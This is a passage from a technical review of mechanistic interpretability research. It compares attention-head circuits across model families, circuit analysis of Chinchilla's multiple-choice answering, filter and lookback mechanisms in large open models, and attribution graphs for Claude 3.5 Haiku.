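Coarse circuits are consistent and unspecific for much the same reason. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons with different functions, and almost every prompt uses some of them, so the same blocks keep appearing in circuits. Ablating a block also removes functions that other tasks depend on. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. One of the other three was a head that attends mostly to the start of the text, whatever the task.

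A neuron has a narrower function, so removing it harms fewer tasks. But two prompts for the same task can need different neurons, as when two sums are solved with different rules of thumb about digits and ranges. The name task is an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. That fits the evidence that attention heads are mainly responsible for selecting the name.

Using features instead of neurons did not solve the problem in Gemma 2 2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tried it. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

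The choice of unit also affects comparisons between model sizes. An MLP block in Pythia-1.4B is four times as wide as one in Pythia-70M, yet each counts as a single component. A circuit with the same number of components in both models could therefore involve far more neurons in the larger one.

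## Which head types recur across model families, and which circuits do not?

Several kinds of attention head recur across model families, including induction heads, successor heads (which count upwards), and copy-suppression heads (which discourage repetition). It is less clear whether unrelated models connect such heads into the same circuits. The broadest comparison got different results in each of three models with about a billion active parameters, but its method may exaggerate how much their circuits differ.

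### Heads that count upwards

A successor head turns an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for such heads by calculating, for each token *t*,

scores(t) = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E · t).

W_E turns the token into a vector, MLP₀ is the first MLP, W_OV combines the head's value and output matrices, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The formula shows what the head would promote if it attended only to *t*. The tested tokens came from eight series, including numbers up to 200, days, months and letters. A head is correct on "Monday" if it scores "Tuesday" above every other day, and it counts as a successor head if it is correct on more than half of the tokens.

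Successor heads exist in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models, from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though GPT-2 Large has none. In Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 scores eight times as high as any other head. Gould and colleagues studied its input with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a few features at a time. They found a feature for each last digit, such as one for 2 that is present in "2", "32", "second" and "February". Pythia-2.8B and a retrained GPT-2 medium had similar features, which fits the evidence that language models represent numbers with a period of 10.

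When they also edited the head's input, replacing the feature for 5 in "fifth" with the one for 7, the head promoted "eighth". Edits to a higher digit worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months. Edits to a lower digit usually failed, and the features did not explain how the head handles days or letters.

The score shows what a head can do, but not what a model uses it for. Gould and colleagues tested Pythia-1.4B on 64 prompts that continued a numbered list, and head 12.0 contributed more to the right answer than any other head in all 64. On ordinary text, however, counting accounted for only 38 per cent of the head's reduction in loss. The head also completes acronyms, such as "MT" for "Microsoft Test Manager". The other models' scores therefore show that the head type recurs, but not that those models count in the same way.

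### Heads that suppress copying

After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, tested both steps on the model's whole vocabulary:

- **Attention.** For 95.7 per cent of tokens, a prediction of that token makes the head attend to the same token more strongly than to any other.
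- **Suppression.** For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the token that the head attends to is among the ten whose scores it lowers most.

They then removed everything the head does apart from these two steps. The two steps alone preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predictions for web text, and few components of any language model have been explained as completely.

Copy suppression also explains the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. When researchers ablate the name movers, these heads have less to suppress, and this reduced suppression accounts for 39 per cent of the self-repair.

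There is less evidence for copy suppression in other models. McDougall and colleagues repeated the attention test on every head in GPT-2 medium, and the two heads that stood out were among the three that push the output most strongly away from the correct name. They found weaker examples in Pythia, but acknowledge that they don't have a mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in these models.

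Heads of this type work against the correct name in GPT-2 small but helped in the Pythia scaling study, so finding them in a new model is not enough to predict their effect on a task.

### Four tasks in three models

Xu used four tasks to test whether the same groups of heads matter in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 8 of the 64 MLPs in each layer for any one token, so about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active for each token. The tasks were choosing a name, completing a year range, continuing a series such as the days of the week, and "variable binding", where the model reads which cities two people live in and must recall one of the cities.

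For each task, Xu chose heads by where they attend. A candidate name mover, for example, attends from the last word to the indirect object more than to the subject. Xu then replaced the outputs of the strongest candidates, usually five, with their averages. As a control, he did the same with random heads from the same layers, in ten separate draws for most of the task-specific groups. On the name task, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

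| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Attend to the subject | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Attend to the indirect object | +7 | −17 | −18 |

The main cause appeared to be previous-token heads in Pythia, subject-suppressing heads in OLMo, and name movers in OLMoE. The effects in OLMo and OLMoE are well above the control, in which random draws lowered accuracy by an average of 6.6 points for OLMo's subject-suppressing heads and 0.5 points for OLMoE's name movers.

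The models also differed on the other tasks. On the year-range task, ablating the five heads that attended most to the starting year lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and less than 1 in OLMo, though it still reduced OLMo's logit difference by 2.0. On the series task, ablating OLMoE's previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 58 points, while ablating the five heads chosen for that task lowered it by only 2. Ablating the equivalent five heads in OLMo lowered accuracy by 81 points, but they were all in the first layer, where ablating five random heads lowered it by 58.

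On variable binding, previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE, with drops of 32 and 38 points. Xu therefore overstates the case in concluding that no two of the twelve task-model combinations share the same main group of heads with an effect of comparable size.

### Why a head that looks right may not matter

An attention pattern shows where a head reads but not what it writes. In GPT-2 small, a search for heads that attend to "Mary" would find both the name movers and the negative name movers, and ablating them together could leave accuracy unchanged. Similarly, heads that attend to the subject might change where the name movers attend, or they might lower the subject's score directly, as the main negative head in GPT-2 medium does.

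A head may also show the expected pattern only as a secondary behaviour. In Pythia, ablating the five candidate heads for variable binding raised accuracy from 49 to 86 per cent, and removing any one of the five also raised it. Four of them attend mainly to the first token. When Xu excluded heads that attend mainly to the first token, the next five candidates did support the task, and ablating them lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same filter failed in OLMo because it excluded the heads that supported the task.

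Backup heads can cause the opposite problem by making an important head look unimportant. GPT-2 small's name movers might well have failed Xu's test too, because other heads largely replace them. Xu suggests that Pythia's name-mover candidates merely read an answer that earlier layers have already computed. But the candidates do contribute, since ablating them along with the subject heads lowered the logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47, giving the wrong name the higher logit.

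The three results for the name task could therefore come from one algorithm. Each group of heads that Xu ablated corresponds to a step in GPT-2 small's circuit, and ablating one group shows whether the model can replace that step. If one model has spare name movers and another has a second way to detect repetition, different ablations will break them even if their steps and connections are the same. Path patching could test this, but Xu did not measure how the heads were connected.

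The three models also look more similar when compared by logit difference than by accuracy. Ablating OLMoE's subject heads barely changed its accuracy but cut its logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so heads that attend to the subject mattered in all three models. Accuracy is a poor measure for OLMoE because its top prediction was neither name on about 41 per cent of prompts. Some of its gains and losses in accuracy may reflect how readily it produces any name.

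Replications based only on attention patterns can show that different models have heads that attend to the same kinds of tokens, but not that the models use those heads for the task. The replications in GPT-2 medium and the smaller Pythia models are less open to this objection because they used path patching.

### How far to trust the comparison

Xu's claim that GPT-2 small can't do the name task conflicts with the 99.3 per cent accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured. In his test, the right name beat the repeated one on 57 per cent of prompts and was the top prediction on only 13 per cent. Two other studies also contradict the claim:

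- Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, found that the right name beat the repeated one in 99.5 per cent of cases and was the top prediction in 97.5 per cent.
- *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives a lower accuracy of 79.7 per cent, which is still far above Xu's figures.

This may be because Xu tested a different model. In his companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, "GPT-2 124M" is a model with GPT-2 small's architecture trained on a different collection of web text. If he used it here too, the result doesn't apply to OpenAI's GPT-2 small. The error would not affect the results for the three larger models.

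The study is also limited because it has a single author, tests few heads at a time and uses one training run of each model. Its strongest control, the ten random draws, doesn't cover the previous-token heads, whose ablation caused the largest effect, the 82-point drop in Pythia. However, ablating the same heads left Pythia's accuracy on year ranges unchanged, so the ablation does not simply break the model.

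Relying on one training run is the most serious limitation, because runs of a single design can also differ in which heads they rely on. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* trained a 51-million-parameter model six times to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. One run relied on four heads in the first layer, and ablating all 32 heads in the last two layers lowered its accuracy only from 99.5 to 94.1 per cent. Another run needed heads in both the first layer and the last two. Some of the differences between Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE could therefore be due to chance.

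### Other seeds, languages and architectures

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained 26 model designs, the largest the size of GPT-2 small, between 5 and 50 times each. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Training with AdamW, which applies weight decay differently, made heads more consistent in the deeper models with almost no loss of performance. The residual stream varied less than the heads, which suggests that different heads can produce similar combined results, although they used different similarity measures for the heads and the residual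 stream.

The best evidence that a whole circuit recurs in unrelated models comes from comparing an English model with a Chinese one. Zhang and colleagues used path patching on GPT-2 small and on CPM, a Chinese model with the same architecture but entirely different training data, and found nearly the same indirect-object circuit in both. The main difference was again in the negative heads. CPM has no negative name movers, but it has a copy-suppression head that takes its information directly from the duplicate-token heads and lowers the score of the repeated name. In this respect, CPM is more like Pythia than like GPT-2 small.

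A single model often uses the same heads for different languages. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each head was active in the multilingual model BLOOM-560M. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the English and Chinese name tasks, compared with 0.48 between the English name task and an English verb-tense task. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) covers verb agreement in 29 languages and five model families. Languages whose verbs change with the subject tended to rely on the same heads, but the study did not compare heads between models.

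*Towards Universality* (2024) reports that Mamba, which has no attention heads, continues repeated patterns with a mechanism similar to a transformer's induction circuit. By contrast, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) applied one procedure to GPT-2 small and the smaller DistilGPT2, and found that the heads that mattered for copying were in different positions in the two models. The paper presents this only as evidence that the procedure works on both models.

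These comparisons support different senses of "the same circuit":

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Successor heads (Gould and colleagues) | Same head types, and a shared motif in the models with last-digit features |
| Copy suppression (McDougall and colleagues) | Same head types |
| Three billion-parameter models (Xu) | Same methods, with some sign of shared head types |
| Retrained small models (Bali and colleagues) | Same head types, judged by attention only and less clearly in middle layers |
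| English and Chinese models (Zhang and colleagues) | Same algorithm, with different negative heads |
| Many languages in one model (Gidi and colleagues) | Same heads, but only within that model |
| Mamba and transformers (*Towards Universality*) | Same algorithm in broad outline |
| GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2 (*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*) | Same methods |

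## Do the methods still work on models with tens of billions of parameters?

Researchers have located the components behind particular tasks in models with up to 70 billion parameters, and have traced the steps of one task in a model with 405 billion. They have had less success explaining what those components compute. The most detailed evidence comes from *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which uses the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla to test methods developed on much smaller models.

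### A task that only the largest model could do

They chose MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt lists four answers labelled A to D, and the model has to give the letter of the right one. They tested three models from the Chinchilla family and also scored them on whether they preferred the text of the right answer:

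| Model size | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the 7-billion-parameter model contains some of the knowledge needed but can't use it to choose the right letter. Lieberum and colleagues confirmed this with questions that need no knowledge, where the model only has to pick the option that matches a given word fragment. Only the largest model did better than chance, although the smaller ones restricted their answers to the four letters. The smaller models may struggle because multiple-choice questions are probably rare in the training text, rather than because the task is inherently hard.

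The study covers how Chinchilla produces the letter for an answer it has identified, but not how it identifies the answer. It uses six subjects on which the model did particularly well.

### From 5,200 components to 45

Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. Lieberum and colleagues narrowed these down in three steps:

1. **Attribution.** They used direct logit attribution to calculate how much each component's output at the end of the prompt raised the right letter's logit above the average for the four letters.
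2. **Selection.** They averaged the results over 128 questions and ranked the components. The top 45, consisting of 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive direct effect.
3. **Patching.** They ran the model on one question but replaced the outputs of all 45 components with their outputs on another. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the second question.

Less than 1 per cent of the components were therefore enough to account for the model's choice of letter. The results were less clear when Lieberum and colleagues patched components one at a time. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, perhaps because later components weaken a strong answer. When the right answer was B, patching almost any single component lowered the score for B. The researchers could not explain this, but suspected that backup components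 were distorting the results.

### How Chinchilla finds the letter

The most important heads are the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. Other heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, or to all four about equally. Late "amplification" heads seem to strengthen an answer the model has already computed. Most of the 13 MLPs also favour one or two letters. Chinchilla's good performance therefore seems to come from a mixture of general and letter-specific parts.

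Each answer's letter comes before its text, and a transformer can't pass information backwards, so nothing at the letter's position can show whether the answer is right. The correct letter heads must get most of that information from elsewhere. Using path patching, Lieberum and colleagues traced it to "content gatherer" heads, which attend to the end of the right answer's text and carry information from there to the end of the prompt. The correct letter heads then use it to find the matching letter. The main content gatherer, head 24.18, had a small direct effect but a large total effect because it works through other heads.

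### Three dimensions, but of what?

Lieberum and colleagues then investigated what determines where the correct letter heads attend. They took each head's queries from the end of the prompt and its keys from the four letters, subtracted the averages, and found the directions in which the rest varied most. Three dimensions captured 65 to 80 per cent of the variance, and restricting the heads to those dimensions did not reduce performance. The keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the corner for the right answer.

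This compression is little evidence of what the dimensions represent. Four points centred on their average never need more than three dimensions, so any head that only had to distinguish four options could show the same compression. The heads might be selecting "the second item in the list" or "the item labelled B", which are always the same item in ordinary questions.

To separate them, the researchers changed the prompts and repeated the test with the compressed heads:

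| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no opening sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | Patching recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers as labels | Chinchilla did the task poorly, and the correct letter heads seemed not to contribute |

With random letters, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but less strongly. The "nth item" account is therefore partly right, as the heads seem to combine general information about an item's place in a list with something specific to A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues tried to write a head's behaviour as a short program, but names such as "item number" were only approximately correct, and the program would not reliably predict what the head does with options labelled 1, 2, C and D.

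Nanda, a co-author, wrote in an informal summary that "nothing fundamentally broke at scale", although finding the circuit took many months of manual work. He guessed that circuits are about equally messy in models of every size. The three-step description of GPT-2 small's name circuit also failed when researchers changed the prompts, which supports his guess. The partial failure in Chinchilla is therefore weak evidence that size makes components harder to explain. A direct comparison would need a smaller model that can do the task, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla can't do it.

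### Do the letter heads recur elsewhere?

Lieberum and colleagues left open whether other models use the same algorithm. The best comparison is with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended attribution graphs to show why a head attends where it does. They gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. A fairly small set of heads attended to option B because it carried a "correct answer" feature. When the researchers suppressed that feature on option B and added it to a wrong option, Haiku's answer changed. They could not work out how the model computes the feature.

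Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined these "answer selection heads" on 129 two-option questions that Haiku normally answers correctly. The heads attended more to the right answer and moved its letter to a later position in the text. Their query features indicate that the model needs to answer a multiple-choice question, and their key features mark the correct answer. Goel and colleagues present these results as preliminary.

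Haiku's heads attend to the answer's text and the line break after it, so they resemble Chinchilla's content gatherers more than its correct letter heads. They also seem to copy the letter from there, which would mean an earlier step had put it there. Lieberum and colleagues considered and rejected this route for Chinchilla, because the heads that write the answer attend to the letters themselves. Kamath and colleagues suspected that later heads in Haiku also attend to the letter, but did not show this. The two models seem to share the step that finds the right answer's text, but may differ in how they get from the text to the letter.

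*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) adds some support for the shared step. It describes "decision heads" that attend mainly to the text of the options and likens them to content gatherers.

The names of these heads also describe only what they do on one kind of prompt. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined one of Haiku's answer selection heads on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples that activated it most. The head seems to copy whatever earlier layers have marked as relevant, for instance when Haiku classifies sentiment or continues a dialogue. Luger and colleagues could not describe this behaviour precisely enough to test their description.

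### Large open models

Three later studies analysed large models with public weights. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) searched for a complete circuit. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) looked for the heads that pick items out of a list. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tested a step-by-step account of how models track what characters in a story believe.

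| Study | Task | Main model | Method | Behaviour explained | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Evaluate true-or-false expressions | CodeLlama-13B | Learned mask over edges | Circuit agrees with the model on 90–91% of prompts | GPT-2 small, on other tasks |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | Find an item of a given kind | Llama-3.3-70B | Patching heads' queries | Patch redirects the answer in 86% of cases | Gemma-2-27B |
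| Prakash and colleagues | Say what a character believes | Llama-3-70B | Patching the residual stream | Answer changes as predicted, in all 80 cases for the final step | Qwen2.5-14B; accuracy only below that |

The percentages aren't comparable because only the first comes from disrupting everything outside a circuit. The other two show that a patch can control the answer, but other mechanisms could also contribute to it.

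### A circuit with 0.04 per cent of the edges

Edge pruning turns the search for a circuit into a training problem. The model's own weights stay fixed, but each edge from a component *j* to a later component *i* gets an adjustable number *z* between 0 and 1. This number mixes *j*'s normal output *y* with its output ỹ on a corrupted prompt:

what *i* receives from *j* = z · y + (1 − z) · ỹ.

The method gives each edge a number, and training pushes most of these numbers towards 0 while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. The edges with high values form the circuit. Unlike attribution patching, which scores each edge separately, this method accounts for which other edges are missing. Running it on CodeLlama-13B required 32 high-end H100 GPUs.

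The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit for prompts with an instruction and another for prompts with three worked examples:

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
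| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Guessing would get half the answers right, so the shared edges perform less well than they may appear to. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model relies largely on the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt, because 62.7 per cent of the smaller circuit's edges are also in the larger one. However, only 653 of the 1,852 edges found in either circuit are in both, which gives a Jaccard score of 0.35. Circuits from repeated searches for a single task in GPT-2 small generally scored 0.5 to 0.7 when compared with each other, so the two CodeLlama circuits may differ by more than the search's variability would explain. But the models and tasks are different, and each CodeLlama circuit comes from a single search.

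Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only one pair of heads in the circuit their search found. The two heads seem to work together to evaluate "a and b" or "a or b". One attends from the operator to the expression before it, and the other attends from the following expression back to the operator. The researchers did not test this interpretation, and they left the rest of the circuit for future work.

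### Heads that filter a list

When Llama-3.3-70B is asked to find the fruit in a list, some attention heads in its middle layers attend to whichever item is a fruit. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that these heads' queries contain the criterion "is this a fruit?". To test this, they copied the queries into the model's run on a prompt that asked for the vehicle in a different list. The heads then attended to the fruit in the new list, and the model named it.

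Patching one head often had too little effect, partly because other heads counteracted the change. The researchers then trained a mask that selected 79 heads, under 2 per cent of the total. Patching these heads also worked when the criterion was a person's profession (84 per cent of cases), but less well for nationality (50 per cent) and hardly at all for rhymes (4 per cent). The patch still worked 80 per cent of the time when the original list contained no fruit, so the queries encode the criterion and not just a particular answer.

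Ablating the filter heads cut the model's accuracy to 22.5 per cent on questions it had answered correctly, while ablating random heads left it at 99.6 per cent. Counting the matching items barely depended on the filter heads, and accuracy stayed at 89.8 per cent without them. In a multiple-choice version, accuracy fell to 0.4 per cent. That is far worse than guessing, so the ablation probably did more than remove the model's knowledge of which option was right.

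The mechanism changes if the question comes before the list. Patching the queries then has almost no effect, because the model has already marked each item as matching or not while reading it. When Sen Sharma and colleagues erased those marks, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, compared with 96 per cent when the question came last.

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the queries of Chinchilla's content gatherers hold a compressed version of the question and match it against each answer. Filter heads are also consistent with this guess. Llama-3.1-8B finds the right item 98 per cent of the time, so it would be a good model for testing whether smaller models have filter heads too.

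### Tracking beliefs by looking back

In one of the stories that Prakash and colleagues used, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. They proposed that it does so in four steps:

1. It gives each character, container and drink an "ordering ID", which records whether it is the first or second of its kind.
2. It copies the IDs of the character and container to the position of the matching drink.
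3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their IDs to the end of the prompt. Attention matches them with the copies at "coffee" and retrieves the ID "second drink".
4. Attention uses that ID to find the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 "lookbacks". In each, the model places two copies of the same information in the text, and attention later uses one copy to find the other.

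The account predicts that copying activations from one story into another can produce an answer that is wrong for both. The researchers used a second story with new drinks, in which the answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink mentioned. They copied the residual stream at the end of that prompt into the run on the original story. When they copied it at about layer 56 of 80 or later, the model answered "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer for both. One would expect this result if those layers hold "first drink" and not yet the name of a drink.

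This experiment reveals more about what the model computes than most work on large models does, because it tests a specific prediction about the information at each stage. But the researchers used only 80 simple stories, all of which the model had answered correctly, and mostly tested whole layers instead of identifying the heads involved. When one character can see what the other does, the model seems to use an additional lookback, but the researchers could not determine exactly what it retrieves. In a more varied set of stories, they found preliminary evidence of similar steps, although the model stored the information in different directions of the residual stream.

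Ordering IDs may also explain the "nth item" signal in Chinchilla. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) discusses a proposal that models answer multiple-choice questions by finding the correct answer's position in the list and then looking up the letter for that position.

Prakash and colleagues repeated their main tests on Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B and found the same mechanism in both. The models come from different families, and the Llama model has almost 30 times as many parameters as the Qwen model, so this is good evidence that the algorithm transfers between large models. Most of the smaller models could not do the task reliably. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 95 per cent accurate when neither character could see the other, but only 72 per cent when the story said who could see whom. Prakash and colleagues required over 80 per cent on both versions, so they did not test it for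 lookbacks, although it was accurate enough to test on the simpler version.

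## What circuit tracing found in a production model

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced parts of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's production models. Much of what they found resembles mechanisms known from smaller models, such as parallel routes to one answer and copying from earlier text. But their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it relies on a substitute for part of the model. Other researchers have since argued that the substitute is unnecessary.

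### From heads to features

Most circuits in GPT-2 small are sets of attention heads. A head or an MLP is large and does many unrelated jobs across ordinary text, so Ameisen and colleagues wanted smaller units, each with one recognisable meaning. Neurons are smaller, but most researchers believed that a typical neuron also mixed several unrelated concepts. The team therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to represent what the MLPs compute as a set of features, such as one for "Texas". Only a few features are active at a time.

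An ordinary transcoder predicts the output of one MLP from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The estimate for the MLP in layer *l* is

estimated output(l) = Σ W(k→l) · a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ l,

where a(k) lists the activations of the features that read from layer *k*, and W(k→l) holds what each of them adds at layer *l*. Training reduces the gap between the estimated and real outputs while keeping most features inactive.

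The cross-layer design shortens the explanations. Models often repeat and strengthen the same information in successive layers, and ordinary transcoders represent each repetition with a new feature. When the prompt paired Zagreb with Croatia and asked for Copenhagen's counterpart, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. Shortening the explanation can also hide real steps. In the longer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features later reinforced each other, which the shorter version omits.

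### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues built a separate graph for each prompt:

1. Replace the output of every MLP with the transcoder's estimate.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, record where each head attends and how much the normalisation steps rescale the residual stream, and freeze both.
3. Add an error term to each estimate to make up the difference from the real MLP output. The substitute now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
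4. Calculate how much each active feature influences each later one. With attention and normalisation frozen, the influence of feature *s* on feature *t* is a(s) · w(s→t), its activation times a fixed weight, and the total input to *t* is the sum of these influences.
5. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the answer.
6. Change some of the features in the original model, and check whether other features and the answer respond as the graph predicts.

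As an invented example of step 4, suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4.0 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 2.0 to that feature's input. If a "state" feature contributes 0.6 and an error term contributes 0.4, the total input is 3.0, and the error term leaves 13 per cent of it unexplained.

Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and keeps about 80 per cent of the explained behaviour. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers also grouped features with similar roles by hand.

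The tests in step 6 are less independent than they look. The researchers usually pushed features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, because setting them to zero often changed too little, and they chose the strengths and layers partly by trial and error. They also kept attention frozen, so a test will almost always confirm a direct link between two features. Changes further downstream, especially in the model's answer, are the informative results.

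A better check is to test the method on a circuit researchers already know. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with GPT-2 small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In the known circuit, certain MLP neurons favour two-digit endings higher than the one in the prompt. The transcoder found relevant features, including several that respond just before larger numbers. But one of the most influential features promoted high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, and another contributed only when the starting year's last two digits were between 06 and 14. Goodfire selected its features with a single prompt, which may explain the narrow range. Still, a graph can describe the right behaviour using different parts from those researchers had already identified.

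### The same method on two models

Ameisen and colleagues applied the method to Haiku and to a small 18-layer research model, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons between a small model and a production model. The figures are for the largest transcoder they trained on each:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Text used to train the transcoder | about 3 billion tokens | about 16 billion tokens |
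| Error in reproducing MLP outputs | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |

The substitute for Haiku has nearly twice the error, even with three times as many features. The number of active features is harder to compare, because it depends partly on how strongly the researchers penalised activity during training.

Without error terms or frozen attention, the substitute for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. In one of the graphs for this model, 61 per cent of the influence on the answer came from the words of the prompt and the rest from error terms. With ordinary transcoders, only 37 per cent came from the prompt.

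The graphs were reasonably good at predicting the effects of ablation. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. But the substitute model and the original responded somewhat differently to interventions. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew in later layers. Short chains in these graphs are therefore more reliable than long ones.

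As with addition, the two models recall a simple fact similarly. To complete "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", both use one path from the name to basketball and another from the word "sport" to sports in general. In the 18-layer model, suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" or the "sport" group of features greatly lowered the score for "basketball" but had much less effect on the other group. This fits the additive account of factual recall in *Summing Up the Facts*.

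Haiku's features are often more abstract than the smaller model's. Lindsey and colleagues recorded which features were active on paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, and calculated the Jaccard overlap between translations. In the middle layers, Haiku shared more features between languages than the smaller model did, and the difference was largest for pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. A researcher who studied only the smaller model would therefore underestimate how much of Haiku's processing is shared across languages.

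### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a memorised direct association between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found two paths from "Dallas" to "Austin" in the attribution graph. In the first, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features for saying the name of a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate features for saying "Austin". The second path consists of direct positive connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features.

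They then intervened on each group of features in Haiku itself:

| Intervention | Effect on other features | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, "Texas" hardly changes | Not among the answers described |
| Suppress "say a capital" | "Say Austin" weakens | Words that are not capitals |
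| Replace "Texas" with "California" | "Say Sacramento" takes over | Sacramento |

For the last test, the researchers took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland and inserted them into the Dallas prompt. This test is the most convincing of the four because the prompt still mentioned Dallas, and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce "Sacramento". The researchers also inserted features for places that are not US states. Some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because the features fit less well into a computation about states.

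Several parts of this graph resemble findings in smaller models. GPT-2 medium's name circuit, for example, also has parallel routes to an answer. Haiku also has a late feature that is active when "Austin" is likely to come next but lowers its score. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure. GPT-2 small's copy-suppression head and the late MLPs in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model also lower the scores of likely answers.

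The graph shows the order of the steps more clearly than how each one works. It doesn't show how the early layers get from the name "Dallas" to "Texas", a gap that also remains in accounts of single-step recall.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues chose their published examples from the quarter of prompts on which their method succeeded, and they warn that even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The examples show that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not how common they are.

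One reason the method fails is that it freezes attention, so it can't explain why a head attends where it does. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why heads attended to it. Elhage and colleagues had explained that step in two-layer models in 2021, so on this point the newer method revealed less about Haiku than the older method had about much smaller models.

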